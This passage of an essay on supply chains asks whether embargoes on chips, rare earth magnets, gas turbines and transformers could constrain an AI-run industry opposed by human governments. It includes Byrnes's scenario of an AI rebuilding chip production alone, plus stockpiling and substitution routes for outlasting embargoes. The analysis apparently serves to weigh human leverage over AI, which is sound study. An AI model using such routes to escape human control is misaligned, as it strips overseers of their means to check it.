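A model can use less arithmetic and still need as much memory as before. Many recent models do less arithmetic by using only a small part of the model for each word. Which part will be needed can't be predicted, so the computer has to keep the entire model in memory. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. Just storing it requires 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 84 gaming cards with 12 gigabytes each.

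The model also has to store notes on its current task, which grow with the length of the text it is working on. An AI that ran a factory for weeks might have a lot to keep track of. Patel expected this need for memory to cause a severe shortage of memory chips, with prices quadrupling and smartphone sales falling by 40% over a year or two.

Newer chips have eased the problem, but an industry under embargo couldn't buy them. Epoch AI's index of how well AI hardware runs finished models accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so much of the recent improvement came with the hardware. Gundlach's estimate would still apply to old chips, but the industry would miss the gains from faster memory.

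Salvage helps less with memory than with other parts. The high-bandwidth memory on an AI chip sits in the same package as the processor, and removing it intact is very difficult. When the memory fails, the owner usually loses the processor as well.

### Chips that cost a few cents

Robot factories could stand idle for lack of much simpler parts even if data centres had all the processors they needed. Each joint of a robot has an electric motor. A standard three-phase motor drive uses six power transistors to switch the current, a microcontroller (a small, cheap computer on one chip), and sensors for the motor's position and current. A humanoid robot with 40 motors needs about 240 power transistors, so a million such robots need about 240 million. Machine tools, pumps and vehicles use the same kinds of parts.

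Spare computing power can't replace all the microcontrollers, sensors and power transistors that machines need. Software might let one microcontroller run several motors, or let a robot estimate a motor's position without a sensor. But a power transistor still has to carry the motor's current, because an AI chip such as an H100 can't.

A dispute over the Dutch company Nexperia showed in 2025 how much trouble a shortage of such parts can cause. Nexperia, which is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic transistors, diodes and logic chips, many of which cost a few cents. It sells over 100 billion components a year. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over the company's major decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose the technology. Four days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers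 in Europe but sent about 70% of its products to China for packaging, the stage that turns a finished wafer into usable parts.

Carmakers ran short within weeks. On 28 October Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and it cut output in the United States and Canada. Suppliers such as Bosch reduced working hours at some German plants. In late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters also stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory, so each half of the company was withholding something the other needed. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the two halves didn't resume normal business, and Honda stopped production at some factories in Japan and China around the new year because it still lacked chips. It expected the shortage to reduce its profit that financial year by about 150 billion yen (roughly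 a billion dollars).

Other companies make close equivalents of Nexperia's parts, but carmakers have to test and approve a replacement before they build it into a car, and they had kept too little stock to last through that process.

Most car factories kept running, though, and an AI-run industry could prepare more thoroughly. If power transistors cost 10 cents each, a robot needs $24 worth. Enough for 100 million robots would cost $2.4 billion, less than a single large chip factory. The parts are small and keep for years, so even the enormous stockpile a fast-growing industry would need might be affordable. The variety of chips would be the difficulty, because factories use thousands of different types. The industry would have to stockpile every type or redesign any machine that used one it had missed.

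Ordinary chips are also much easier to make than AI processors. Factories in many countries produce them with old processes and without EUV machines. An industry that expected an embargo should build such a factory first, since its chips would keep the robots running while the industry worked on harder ones. The factory could also supply chips for the machines that make those harder chips. Patel compares the chip industry to a snake eating its own tail because lithography machines themselves contain many chips, mostly fairly ordinary ones.

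### Could an AI start again from a few chips?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that a capable AI could survive with very little equipment. Byrnes imagines that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, build more robots from scrap, and repair one another. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes thinks well-kept GPUs could last for decades. The AI would take a long time to rebuild chip production, but it would have no deadline.

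A critic replied that without people to maintain them, power stations would fail within weeks or months, and the grid within days. Replacing the supply chains the AI relied on would take months or years, so it would lose its electricity long before it finished. Byrnes answered that his example included a solar panel for this reason. A good electrical engineer could connect a chip to a panel using car batteries and other common parts, so the AI should be able to do the same. The critic, who had overlooked the panel, agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

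So the two disagreed mainly about time. One chip per mind also fits Carlsmith's central estimate. At the top of his range, each mind would need about 50 H100s, and the robots would take far longer to collect a useful workforce.

Byrnes also thinks the AI could make chips more simply than people do, using electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns directly onto the wafer. It can print finer details than EUV, and the machines are much easier to build, but they are extremely slow. Byrnes suggests filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them, which no company would pay for today.

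The Dutch firm Mapper came closest to making the method fast. It developed a machine with tens of thousands of beams, designed to pattern about one wafer an hour, but went bankrupt in 2018. At that speed, it would take about 230 machines to match the rated output of one current EUV machine. That would be a terrible investment for a chipmaker, but it might be a reasonable one for an industry with cheap robots and no other way to get leading-edge chips. The industry would still have to make the machines reliable, which Mapper never had the chance to do, and it would need all the other equipment in a chip factory.

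Byrnes's argument makes permanent dependence on human chipmakers look unlikely, but it is much less reassuring for an AI at war. An AI alone on Earth could spend 20 years learning to make chips, while one with enemies would have to learn before they destroyed its factories or outgrew them. But an AI-run industry would start with mines, power plants and perhaps millions of processors, so it could skip most of the scavenging in the early years of Byrnes's story.

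## Which metals could be withheld, and for how long would it hurt?

Withholding rare earths would probably affect an AI-run industry's robots more than withholding any other metal. Robots need small, strong motors, and the best of these contain rare earth magnets. Chips, cutting tools and turbines need other metals, but the industry could more easily make or do without most of those metals.

### Plentiful in the ground

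There are 17 rare earths, and ores containing them occur on every continent. In *Rare Earths*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Johnston (2026) puts world mine output in 2025 at about 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide and reserves at more than 85 million tonnes. Those reserves would last over 200 years at the 2025 rate of mining. China has about half of them, and Brazil, India and Australia have most of the rest.

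A fast-growing industry would use up the known reserves sooner. If it started with 1% of today's world consumption and grew at 0.59 a year, they would last it about 16 years. That is still long enough that running out would be a minor worry in a conflict.

Rare earths are harder to process than to mine. In 2021 American mines produced 42,400 tonnes, but American plants made only 120 tonnes of separated compounds and metals, and the country exported nearly everything it mined. By 2025 those plants were making 8,900 tonnes, but Johnston calculates that the United States still depended on imports for about two-thirds of the compounds and metals it used.

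Dysprosium and terbium, two of the metals used in magnets, are a partial exception. They come mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, which together mined about 83% of the world's supply in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare Earth Elements*. Other countries have such clays, but few mine them.

### From ore to magnet

Miners either crush hard ores and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths, or wash the rare earths out of clay with a salt solution. Both methods produce a mixture of elements that react almost identically.

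To separate rare earths, refiners dissolve the mixture in acid and stir it with an oily liquid that binds some of them slightly more strongly than others. When the two liquids settle into layers, the oily one holds a little more of the elements it binds more strongly. Refiners repeat this many times, with the liquids flowing in opposite directions through a long chain of tanks.

The chain is long because each stage separates neighbouring elements only slightly. Suppose each stage changes the ratio of two neighbouring elements by a factor of 1.5. To produce both at 99.9% purity, the ratio at one end of the chain has to be a million times the ratio at the other. Since 1.5³⁴ is about a million, this takes at least 34 stages. That minimum assumes the plant sends almost all of its product back through the chain, so real plants need more stages, plus further chains for the other elements. The IEA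 puts the total at dozens to hundreds of stages.

The result is a set of oxide powders. Refiners turn neodymium oxide into metal by passing electricity through molten salt, and usually make the heavier metals by heating their compounds with calcium. A magnet maker then melts neodymium with iron and boron, cools the alloy into flakes and mills them to a fine powder. It presses the powder in a strong magnetic field to line up the grains, then bakes it into a solid block. It cuts the block, coats the pieces and magnetises them.

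China leads at every stage. The figures for 2024 come from the IEA and the one for 2020 from the US Department of Energy.

| Stage | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining of magnet rare earths | 60% (2024) |
| Separation and refining | 91% (2024) |
| Metal making | About 90% (2020) |
| Magnets made by pressing and baking | 94% (2024) |

The IEA reported this July that refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025, as new American projects started and Malaysia produced more. Mines and plants outside China and Myanmar can meet 45% of their regions' demand for mined magnet rare earths, 20% for refined ones and only 14% for magnets.

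The machinery is also hard to buy. Equipment for making metals, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much when it comes from outside China, and it often takes two or three times as long to arrive. Only one company outside China sells equipment for coating magnets with dysprosium or terbium and baking the metal in. China has restricted exports of much of this technology since 2023. Some of the knowledge is unwritten, as in chipmaking. The IEA mentions in particular how to bake magnets to a customer's specification and how to cut them quickly and precisely.

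### How much a robot needs

Iron provides most of the magnetism in a neodymium magnet, and the neodymium keeps that magnetism pointing in one direction. This effect weakens as the magnet heats up, and the field from a motor's windings can then demagnetise the magnet. Dysprosium and terbium increase its resistance to demagnetisation, which allows some magnets to work at up to 230°C. The IEA puts these heavier metals at 8.5–11% of the magnet's weight in electric car motors, and slightly less in industrial motors.

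A motor's turning force depends on its magnetic field strength multiplied by the current. If the field were half as strong, the motor would need twice the current to produce the same force, and its windings would give off four times as much heat. The motor would have to be larger to avoid overheating.

Most published estimates put the magnets in a humanoid robot at 2 to 4 kilograms, about the same as in an electric car's main motor. Rare earths make up nearly a third of that weight, so a robot with 3 kilograms of magnets contains about 1 kilogram of them. If a tenth of that kilogram were dysprosium, the kilogram would cost about $100 at Johnston's average prices for 2025, or about 0.3% of the cost of a $30,000 robot. As with chips, this low cost is a poor guide to how much harm an embargo would do.

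China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, enough for 19 million such robots. Factories elsewhere could make enough magnets for perhaps 5 or 6 million robots a year if all their output went to robots. An industry that started with a million robots and doubled their number every year would need more than that in its fourth year. A Chinese embargo would therefore do little to stop the industry from building its first million robots, but it could prevent it from building the next ten million.

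### What happened when China restricted sales

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands. Japan arrested the captain, and traders soon reported that Chinese rare earths had stopped arriving. The stoppage lasted about two months. China denied ordering it, and some economists have found little trace of it in Japanese customs records.

China had also cut its export quota for all countries from about 50,000 tonnes in 2009 to 30,000 in 2010, which probably did more to raise prices. They rose as much as tenfold, according to the IEA. They peaked in mid-2011 and had lost most of the increase by the end of 2012. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

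High rare earth prices brought in new suppliers. Japanese investors put $250 million into the Australian company Lynas, which opened a refinery in Malaysia in late 2012 and is still the largest rare earth producer outside China. An American company, Molycorp, reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. An AI-run industry could keep an unprofitable plant open to secure its supply, which many governments now wish they had done.

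China's next restrictions had a quicker effect. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers halted production lines. China then granted more licences, and by August exports had recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes.

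The price of dysprosium in Europe tripled within about a month, to $850 a kilogram, and terbium rose to about $3,000. But *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) gives an average dysprosium price of $239 for the year, slightly lower than in 2024. That average, which would suggest the controls had no effect, probably follows prices in China, where there was no shortage.

Elon Musk said in April 2025 that the controls had also affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, because China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. Tesla later fell far short of its plan to build thousands of the robots that year. But reports mostly attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of making good hands, so it isn't clear how much the controls delayed production.

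In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths, including holmium, which magnet makers had started using in place of dysprosium, and required licences for some foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. China suspended these controls for a year after talks with the United States. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, and China extended it the day before, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April 2025 licensing rules have stayed in force throughout (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), though China has given some exporters general licences.

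In both 2010 and 2025, shortages began within weeks and eased within months, mainly because China resumed sales. Neither episode shows how long buyers would have taken to replace Chinese supply. The experience of companies that tried to do so is better evidence.

### Gallium, germanium, tungsten and turbine metals

China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the IEA follows most closely, with an average share of about 70%, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). It has restricted exports of several that matter for chips and machinery.

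Gallium is used in radar, fast-switching power chips and some magnets. It is a by-product that builds up in the liquid refineries use to extract aluminium oxide from ore, and China makes about 99% of the world's new supply. Germanium is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. It comes mostly from zinc smelting and coal ash, and China makes about 60% of it.

A higher price for a by-product doesn't lead producers to make much more of the main metal. But most aluminium oxide refineries don't recover their gallium, so they could start producing it by adding equipment. A Greek refinery that announced such a project in early 2025 expected it to take about three years. An AI-run industry that made its own aluminium would already have the raw material for gallium.

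China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. It exported about 5 tonnes of gallium products and 8 tonnes of germanium products in July, and none in August. Exports resumed that autumn in smaller amounts. By 2025, gallium cost more than twice as much outside China as it had before the controls, and germanium more than three times as much. No major chip factory seems to have closed as a result, partly because chipmakers use so little of either metal.

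China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year, though exporters still needed licences (Tom's Hardware). It has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

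Tungsten might cause more trouble for an industry that is building machines as fast as it can. Tools that cut hard steel are usually made of tungsten carbide, and they wear out. Chipmakers also use tungsten to connect layers of a chip. Calcalist's *The AI revolution has a supply chain problem* reports that China controls nearly 80% of the supply, and that its export limits have raised prices sharply and depleted Western stocks. New mines take years to open. The Canadian company Almonty bought the disused Sangdong mine in South Korea in 2015 and brought up its first ore about ten years later, though raising money took up much of that time. But worn tools are easy to collect and recycle, and ceramic tools can do some of the cutting.

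The hottest blades in jet engines and some power turbines contain rhenium, which stops the metal from slowly stretching under load. The world produces only about 60 tonnes a year, mostly as a by-product of molybdenum, which is itself a by-product of copper mining. Chile is the largest producer, so China couldn't cut off the supply alone. When the price soared in the 2000s, General Electric responded within a few years by developing a blade alloy with half as much rhenium. The same blades also need cobalt, tantalum and hafnium, and coatings that contain yttrium, one of the rare earths under licence. The average price of yttrium oxide rose 42% in 2025, USGS (2026) reports, and prices in Europe rose many times more.

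### What a cut-off would cost

In 2024 the USGS estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. It expected gallium's price to rise by more than 150% and germanium's by 26%. Gallium accounted for most of the estimated loss.

The IEA's estimate for rare earths is about two thousand times as large. If China applied its October 2025 controls in full and granted no licences, $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China would be at risk. All the rare earths sold in a year are worth about $6.4 billion.

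The two estimates differ mostly because the agencies used different methods. The IEA added up the full sale price of every product that contains a rare earth magnet, so a car that sells for $40,000 and needs a magnet for its power steering counts as $40,000 at risk. This assumes that carmakers can't find another magnet or redesign the steering, which is the zero-elasticity case. The IEA also compares the total with GDP and gets almost 10%, but sales and GDP measure different things. The price of the car includes steel and tyres that their makers could still sell to someone else. The USGS assumed that prices would rise and buyers would adjust, so its estimate is nearer to what would happen after factories had time to respond.

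In the first months of a complete embargo, the IEA's assumptions would probably be more accurate for factories with no stock. But stocks are cheap. The IEA calculates that a year's worth of the rare earth materials and magnets the rest of the world imports from China would cost a little over $2.5 billion.

An AI-run industry might have more trouble getting enough magnets than paying for them. Magnets for 100 million robots would weigh 300,000 tonnes, more than China exports in five years. Buying that many would take a long time and use up most of the world's spare supply.

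### Ways round, and how long they took

The quickest response is to use less. Honda and Daido Steel introduced a hybrid car motor without dysprosium or terbium in 2016, six years after the first shortage. Japan's total rare earth demand is still nearly 30% below its 2010 level, which the IEA credits largely to government-backed redesign. In 2025 magnet makers began switching to holmium and gadolinium within months, but a determined supplier can restrict substitutes too. China already controlled gadolinium exports and soon added holmium to its control list.

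Motors can also work without rare earths. Most large motors in pumps, fans and conveyors use electromagnets, and so do some electric cars. The IEA says rare earth motors use 20–40% less energy than ordinary ones. An industry with plenty of electricity could accept the higher energy use in stationary factory machines.

Ferrite, a cheap ceramic made mostly from iron oxide, is the main alternative to neodymium magnets, but it stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for its size. In cars, clever design makes up for much of this, and a ferrite motor is estimated to weigh around 30% more. Neodymium is harder to replace in robot arms and legs, because each joint has to carry the weight of the motors beyond it.

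If a 60-kilogram humanoid has 15 kilograms of motors, making them 30% heavier would add 4.5 kilograms, and the hips and knees would need to be stronger to carry it. The true penalty would probably be larger, since car motors make up for weak magnets partly by spinning very fast, which robot joints can't easily do. The robot would be slower and need charging more often, but it would still be useful. The industry could also use fewer humanoids and more arms on fixed bases. Niron, an American company, is building a factory for iron nitride magnets, which could in theory rival neodymium ones, but nobody has yet made them in large quantities or shown that they last.

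Recycling could supply the industry while it is small, but not once it is large. The IEA estimates that discarded electronics and appliances contain about 50,000 tonnes of rare earths, enough for 50 million robots. People recover little of it because the magnets are small and hard to remove, though this might be less of an obstacle if robots did the slow work. A scrapped electric car has roughly enough magnets for one humanoid.

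But recycling helps most when an industry has stopped growing. An industry growing at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year becomes 365 times as large in ten years. If its machines lasted ten years, magnets recycled from worn-out machines would meet less than 0.3% of its needs by then.

The industry would eventually need its own mines, refineries and magnet factories. The table shows how long people have taken to set up some of these.

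| Measure | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets without heavy rare earths | Honda and Daido Steel | 6 years |
| Refining ore that a country already mines | United States, from 120 to 8,900 tonnes a year | 4 years |
| A magnet factory | Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | About 2 years |
| A new rare earth mine | Average for new projects outside China and Myanmar | About 8 years |
| Recovering gallium at an existing refinery | Greek project | About 3 years, planned |

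These times suggest that dnhkng's earlier estimate of seven to ten years for a rare earth processing plant is too long for an industry that already has ore. The times also include delays that an AI-run industry might avoid. Mining companies wait for permits, for investors and for customers to test the product. They also have to find buyers for cerium and lanthanum, cheap rare earths that come out of the same ore and flood the market if output rises. An industry producing for itself could store them instead of selling them.

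The think tank CSIS is less optimistic. According to Mining Technology, it believes that "no single country" has the money or technical capacity to copy China's whole supply chain. This is plausible for technical capacity but hard to believe for money. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, which would pay for only two or three leading-edge chip factories.

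If the industry already had a mine and could build its own equipment, it could replace most of its neodymium magnets in perhaps two to four years. Dysprosium and terbium would take longer to replace without the right clays, but the industry could use magnets that contain neither metal in joints that stay cool. It could start much of the work at once, and it could probably build the tanks and furnaces, which are far simpler than an EUV machine. The main uncertainty is how many trial batches it would need before its magnets were good enough.

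Two to four years is long enough to matter, because an industry growing at 0.59 a year would normally become three to ten times as large in that time. But an embargo on magnets alone wouldn't stop all of that growth, since mines, power plants and fixed machinery could keep expanding by using heavier motors.

### Who could use this power

Only China could impose most of these embargoes, and they would help only the side China joined. If the AI-run industry had developed in China, or if China chose to trade with it, the United States and Europe would have few magnets to withhold and might lose their own supply.

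Such a loss would affect weapons as well as cars. Missiles, drones and fighter jets all use rare earth magnets, and the IEA counts almost $600 billion of defence production as at risk. All the terbium compounds and metals that the United States imported directly between 2021 and 2024 came from China, according to Johnston. Governments could give weapons makers first claim on any stocks, which would leave fewer magnets for civilian factories just when people might be trying to increase production.

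If China joined the other human governments, a magnet embargo could be one of the quickest to take effect, because the Chinese government already records and licenses these exports. Myanmar would also matter, since it mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, much of it informally. But Myanmar sends most of its ore to China for refining, so an industry that bought the ore would still need a way to refine it.

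## Would withholding turbines and transformers limit its power supply?

Every mine, factory and data centre needs electricity. In Binder's growth model, power is the slowest of the important sectors to expand, because it is already a large part of the economy and every new plant takes a lot of capital. Withholding turbines and transformers might therefore slow the rest of the industry as well as its power supply.

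Even with unlimited energy, other inputs would limit growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 1.15 a year for an economy that runs on today's mix of fuels and has removed everything that exists only for human workers. If energy took no resources to produce, the rate would rise to about 1.5, at which point machine tools and steel would limit growth.

### Gas turbines

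A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a set of blades. In a combined-cycle plant, the leftover heat also boils water for a steam turbine, and the best plants turn more than 60% of the gas's energy into electricity. Hotter exhaust makes the turbine more efficient. In the newest models, the exhaust reaches the first blades at around 1,600°C, above the melting point of their nickel alloy. The blades survive because cooler air flows through channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface.

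Ordinary metal is a mass of small crystals, and at these temperatures the boundaries between them slip and crack. Makers therefore grow many of the hottest blades as single crystals. The foundry pours molten alloy into a ceramic mould and lowers the mould out of the furnace at a few millimetres a minute, so the metal hardens from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the base lets only one crystal through. If a stray crystal forms, the foundry usually has to scrap the blade. Few firms can cast large blades this way, and the same firms supply jet engine makers.

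Three companies make most of the world's large turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Patel's interviewer recalled an estimate that together they could produce about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. Orders far exceed that. GE Vernova reported that its orders and reservations rose from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. The total had reached 116 gigawatts by the end of June, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). It expects at least 130 gigawatts by the end of this year, at an average price per kilowatt almost 50% higher than in 2025 (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026).

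The makers are expanding. GE Vernova had added hundreds of workers and machines by October 2025 (Utility Dive, 2025). In September its chief executive said it was speeding up its additions to gas power capacity by 50% this year (Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*). But the makers remember the last slump, when General Electric cut 12,000 jobs in its power business. They don't seem short of money. Siemens Energy's free cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion in its latest financial year, and it plans to buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares (Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, 2026).

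A five-year wait for a turbine is mostly a queue, so South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is a better guide to how long an AI-run industry would need to build its own. Doosan began developing a large gas turbine in 2013, finished the first one in 2019 and had it running commercially in 2023. It has since overtaken Siemens Energy in American gas turbine orders, according to ServerNews. Doosan already made steam turbines when it started, so six to ten years may be about right for a capable newcomer that wants a modern design.

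An industry that needed power quickly could build an older turbine design instead. Large turbines from the 1980s ran several hundred degrees cooler than modern ones and didn't need single-crystal blades. Without a steam turbine attached, they turned about a third of the gas's energy into electricity. The industry would burn nearly twice as much gas as a modern plant for the same power, but this would matter little if it controlled a gas field.

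An embargo would also affect turbines that the industry already owned. Their hottest parts, including blades, need replacing every few years, and service makes up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion in outstanding orders. Without new blades, the industry would have to run its turbines cooler, take parts from some to repair others, or learn to cast blades before the ones it had wore out.

### Transformers and switchgear

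Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for transmission along power lines and lower it again at the other end. Sending 1,000 megawatts takes a current of 50,000 amps at 20,000 volts, but only 2,500 amps at 400,000 volts. Heat loss in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts the loss by a factor of 400.

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. The voltage across a coil is

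V = 4.44 × f × N × A × B

where f is the frequency of the current, N the number of turns in the coil, A the core's cross-section and B the peak magnetic field in the steel. Grids run at only 50 or 60 cycles a second, so high voltages need big cores and many turns. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes.

The cores of power transformers are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3% silicon. Steelmakers roll and heat it repeatedly until its crystals line up, so that it magnetises easily in one direction and wastes little energy. Few mills make it, and the United States has just one producer. Workers stack thin sheets of the steel into a core and wind the coils from paper-wrapped copper wire, which takes skill and can take weeks. They then dry the coils under vacuum, because moisture would weaken the insulation, and fill the tank with oil. Finally, they test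 the transformer with pulses that can exceed a million volts, and if it fails they may have to take it apart.

The IEA reported in early 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for large transformers and that waits had almost doubled since 2021. Building one presumably takes no longer than it did then, so much of the wait is probably time spent in a queue.

Switchgear has also been scarce, and American buyers have reported waits of two or three years for the largest circuit breakers. A breaker has to cut off a huge current within a fraction of a second, even though the current tends to keep flowing as an arc through the gap. High-voltage breakers usually put out the arc with sulphur hexafluoride, a potent greenhouse gas. In August GE Vernova (2026) launched a 170,000-volt model that avoids it, but an AI-run industry could keep using the old gas.

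Manufacturers have been buying one another to secure supplies. In February, GE Vernova paid $5.3 billion for the half of Prolec GE it didn't already own (GE Vernova, 2026). Prolec makes transformers and has about 10,000 employees at seven sites. GE Vernova is also buying Trench, for a reported $9 billion. Trench makes bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry a conductor through a transformer's wall. These deals add no factories, but at these prices an AI-run industry could buy a company like Prolec for about the price of one leading-edge chip factory, if people were still willing to sell.

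New transformer factories are also fairly cheap. In 2024, Siemens Energy announced one in North Carolina that would cost about $150 million and start production roughly three years later. Robots might take a while to learn to wind the coils, but the work is much closer to ordinary manufacturing than making EUV mirrors is.

The materials in transformers have substitutes too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a transformer wound with aluminium is about 1.3 times the size of a copper one. Power companies used transformers made with ordinary silicon steel for decades before grain-oriented steel appeared in the 1930s. Those transformers wasted more energy and needed larger cores, but they worked. Dozens of firms in China, South Korea, India and Europe also make large transformers, so a transformer embargo would need far more countries to cooperate than a turbine embargo.

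### Doing without large transformers

An industry that generated power next to its factories would need few large transformers. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which aluminium smelters, data centres and motor drives use, so much of the power would never have to be converted to alternating current.

Short distances also save a lot of material. For an advanced solar system with storage, Binder estimates that making the wiring and other electrical equipment takes 0.07 megajoules of energy per watt if the factories are right beside it. At 1,000 kilometres, it takes 0.57, which is more than making the panels and batteries combined. The industry would have to put its factories where the sun or gas was, and each site would need its own reserves.

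Solid-state transformers could replace some of the remaining ones. They use power transistors to raise the frequency to thousands of cycles a second. By the formula above, raising it from 50 to 10,000 would allow a core with one two-hundredth of the cross-section, but the actual saving is smaller because cores have to run at weaker fields at high frequency. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova has an order from a large data-centre company for a 6-megawatt unit. These transformers need little electrical steel but many high-voltage transistors, which a chip embargo might cover.

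Transmitting power over long distances as direct current would do less to avoid the need for transformers. The stations at each end of a high-voltage direct-current line usually need large transformers, as well as specialised converters that few companies make. GE Vernova (2026) agreed in August to set up a joint venture for these converters with South Korea's LS Electric.

### Engines and fuel cells

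Patel thinks power is a much easier problem than chips, because there are so many ways to generate it. He says only three firms make combined-cycle turbines, but his company tracks 16 that sell equipment for generating electricity from gas. Some turn aircraft engines into small turbines. About ten make large piston engines, and one data centre in New Jersey uses ship engines. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction. Patel expects each of these to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and all of them together hundreds. When his interviewer mentioned that Elon Musk couldn't get a certain turbine blade until after 2030, Patel suggested accepting a less efficient machine.

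His main argument is that data centres can afford much more expensive power. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, but a data centre could pay $3,500 and barely raise its total costs. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

Patel's argument is convincing for data centres but less so for an industry that also makes metal. A tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $750 at $50 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would add roughly a quarter to the price of the aluminium. Patel also assumes that all the suppliers are willing to sell. Bloom's fuel cells contain scandium, one of seven rare earths for which China began requiring export licences in April 2025, so a separate embargo on scandium could restrict their supply.

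Still, Patel is probably right about engines. They need no single-crystal blades, and the skills to build engines are widespread. Carmakers build more than 70 million combustion engines a year. At 100 kilowatts each, those engines have a combined capacity of 7,000 gigawatts, over a hundred times that of the large turbines built each year. Nobody would choose to run a grid on car engines, because they would need generators attached and would wear out within months if they ran day and night. Truck and ship engines last much longer. An AI-run industry that already made vehicles could probably convert some of its production lines within a year or two. Its robots could install the engines, which would avoid the shortage of electricians that Patel sees as a huge constraint on human builders. His interviewer estimates that 100 gigawatts of data centres would take 400,000 workers.

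Patel also suggests using the public grid's spare capacity, though people at war with the industry would presumably disconnect it from the grid. American power companies keep this capacity for the hottest days of the year. He thinks data centres could use 20% of the grid, or about 200 gigawatts, if batteries or backup generators covered those peaks.

### Solar power and its cost in growth

Solar panels need neither turbines nor fuel, but an economy that relies on them grows more slowly. The table shows Binder's estimates of the growth rate if a single technology supplied the whole grid, before allowing for construction delays. The doubling times follow from the rates.

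| Power source | Growth rate with 2023 technology | Doubling time | Growth rate with technology projected for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-heavy mix | 0.79 a year | 11 months | Not given |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 15 months | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 17 months | 0.51 |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries | 0.37 | 22 months | 0.49 |

Four hours of batteries wouldn't last the night. A real solar-powered industry would have to buy more batteries and grow even more slowly, or let many of its factories stand idle after dark. Some factories, such as aluminium smelters, can't stand idle all night because the metal in them can freeze solid if the power fails for more than a few hours.

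Binder's later calculation gives a larger drop in growth, from 1.15 a year to 0.48, even for a grid built from solar panels. In the table, solar without storage lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.61. It isn't clear why the two differ so much, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though growth falls in both calculations.

If the penalty lengthened the doubling time from one year to two, an industry that started with 1% of human output would take over six years longer to catch up. But a large industry would eventually have to give up much of its fossil fuel. Binder calculates that the world's remaining oil is enough to build only about one more economy the size of today's, and that natural gas would become a serious limit when the economy reached around eight to ten times today's size.

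Better designs could also remove most of the penalty. Today's panels have heavy glass and frames so that they last 25 years or more. An industry that doubles every year has little use for such long-lived panels, because most of its panels are always new. Binder sketches a thin panel meant to last one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to make it, compared with about a year for today's panels. The design relies on perovskite tandem cells, which nobody has yet produced at anything like this scale, so it is better evidence of what is physically possible than of what the industry could build in the first years of an embargo.

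In the meantime, the industry would have to buy panels and batteries or make ordinary ones. The IEA puts China's share at more than 80% in every stage of making solar panels, and China makes over three-quarters of the world's batteries. In 2024, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped more than half of all solar inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. Since July 2025, China has also restricted exports of some technology for making battery materials.

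An embargo on turbines by the United States, Germany and Japan would work much better if China joined it, because China could otherwise supply the industry itself. An embargo on solar panels would have much less effect on an industry that had bought them before the conflict. Panels need no fuel and few spare parts, so they would keep producing nearly all of their original output for decades.

### Doubling a 100-gigawatt system

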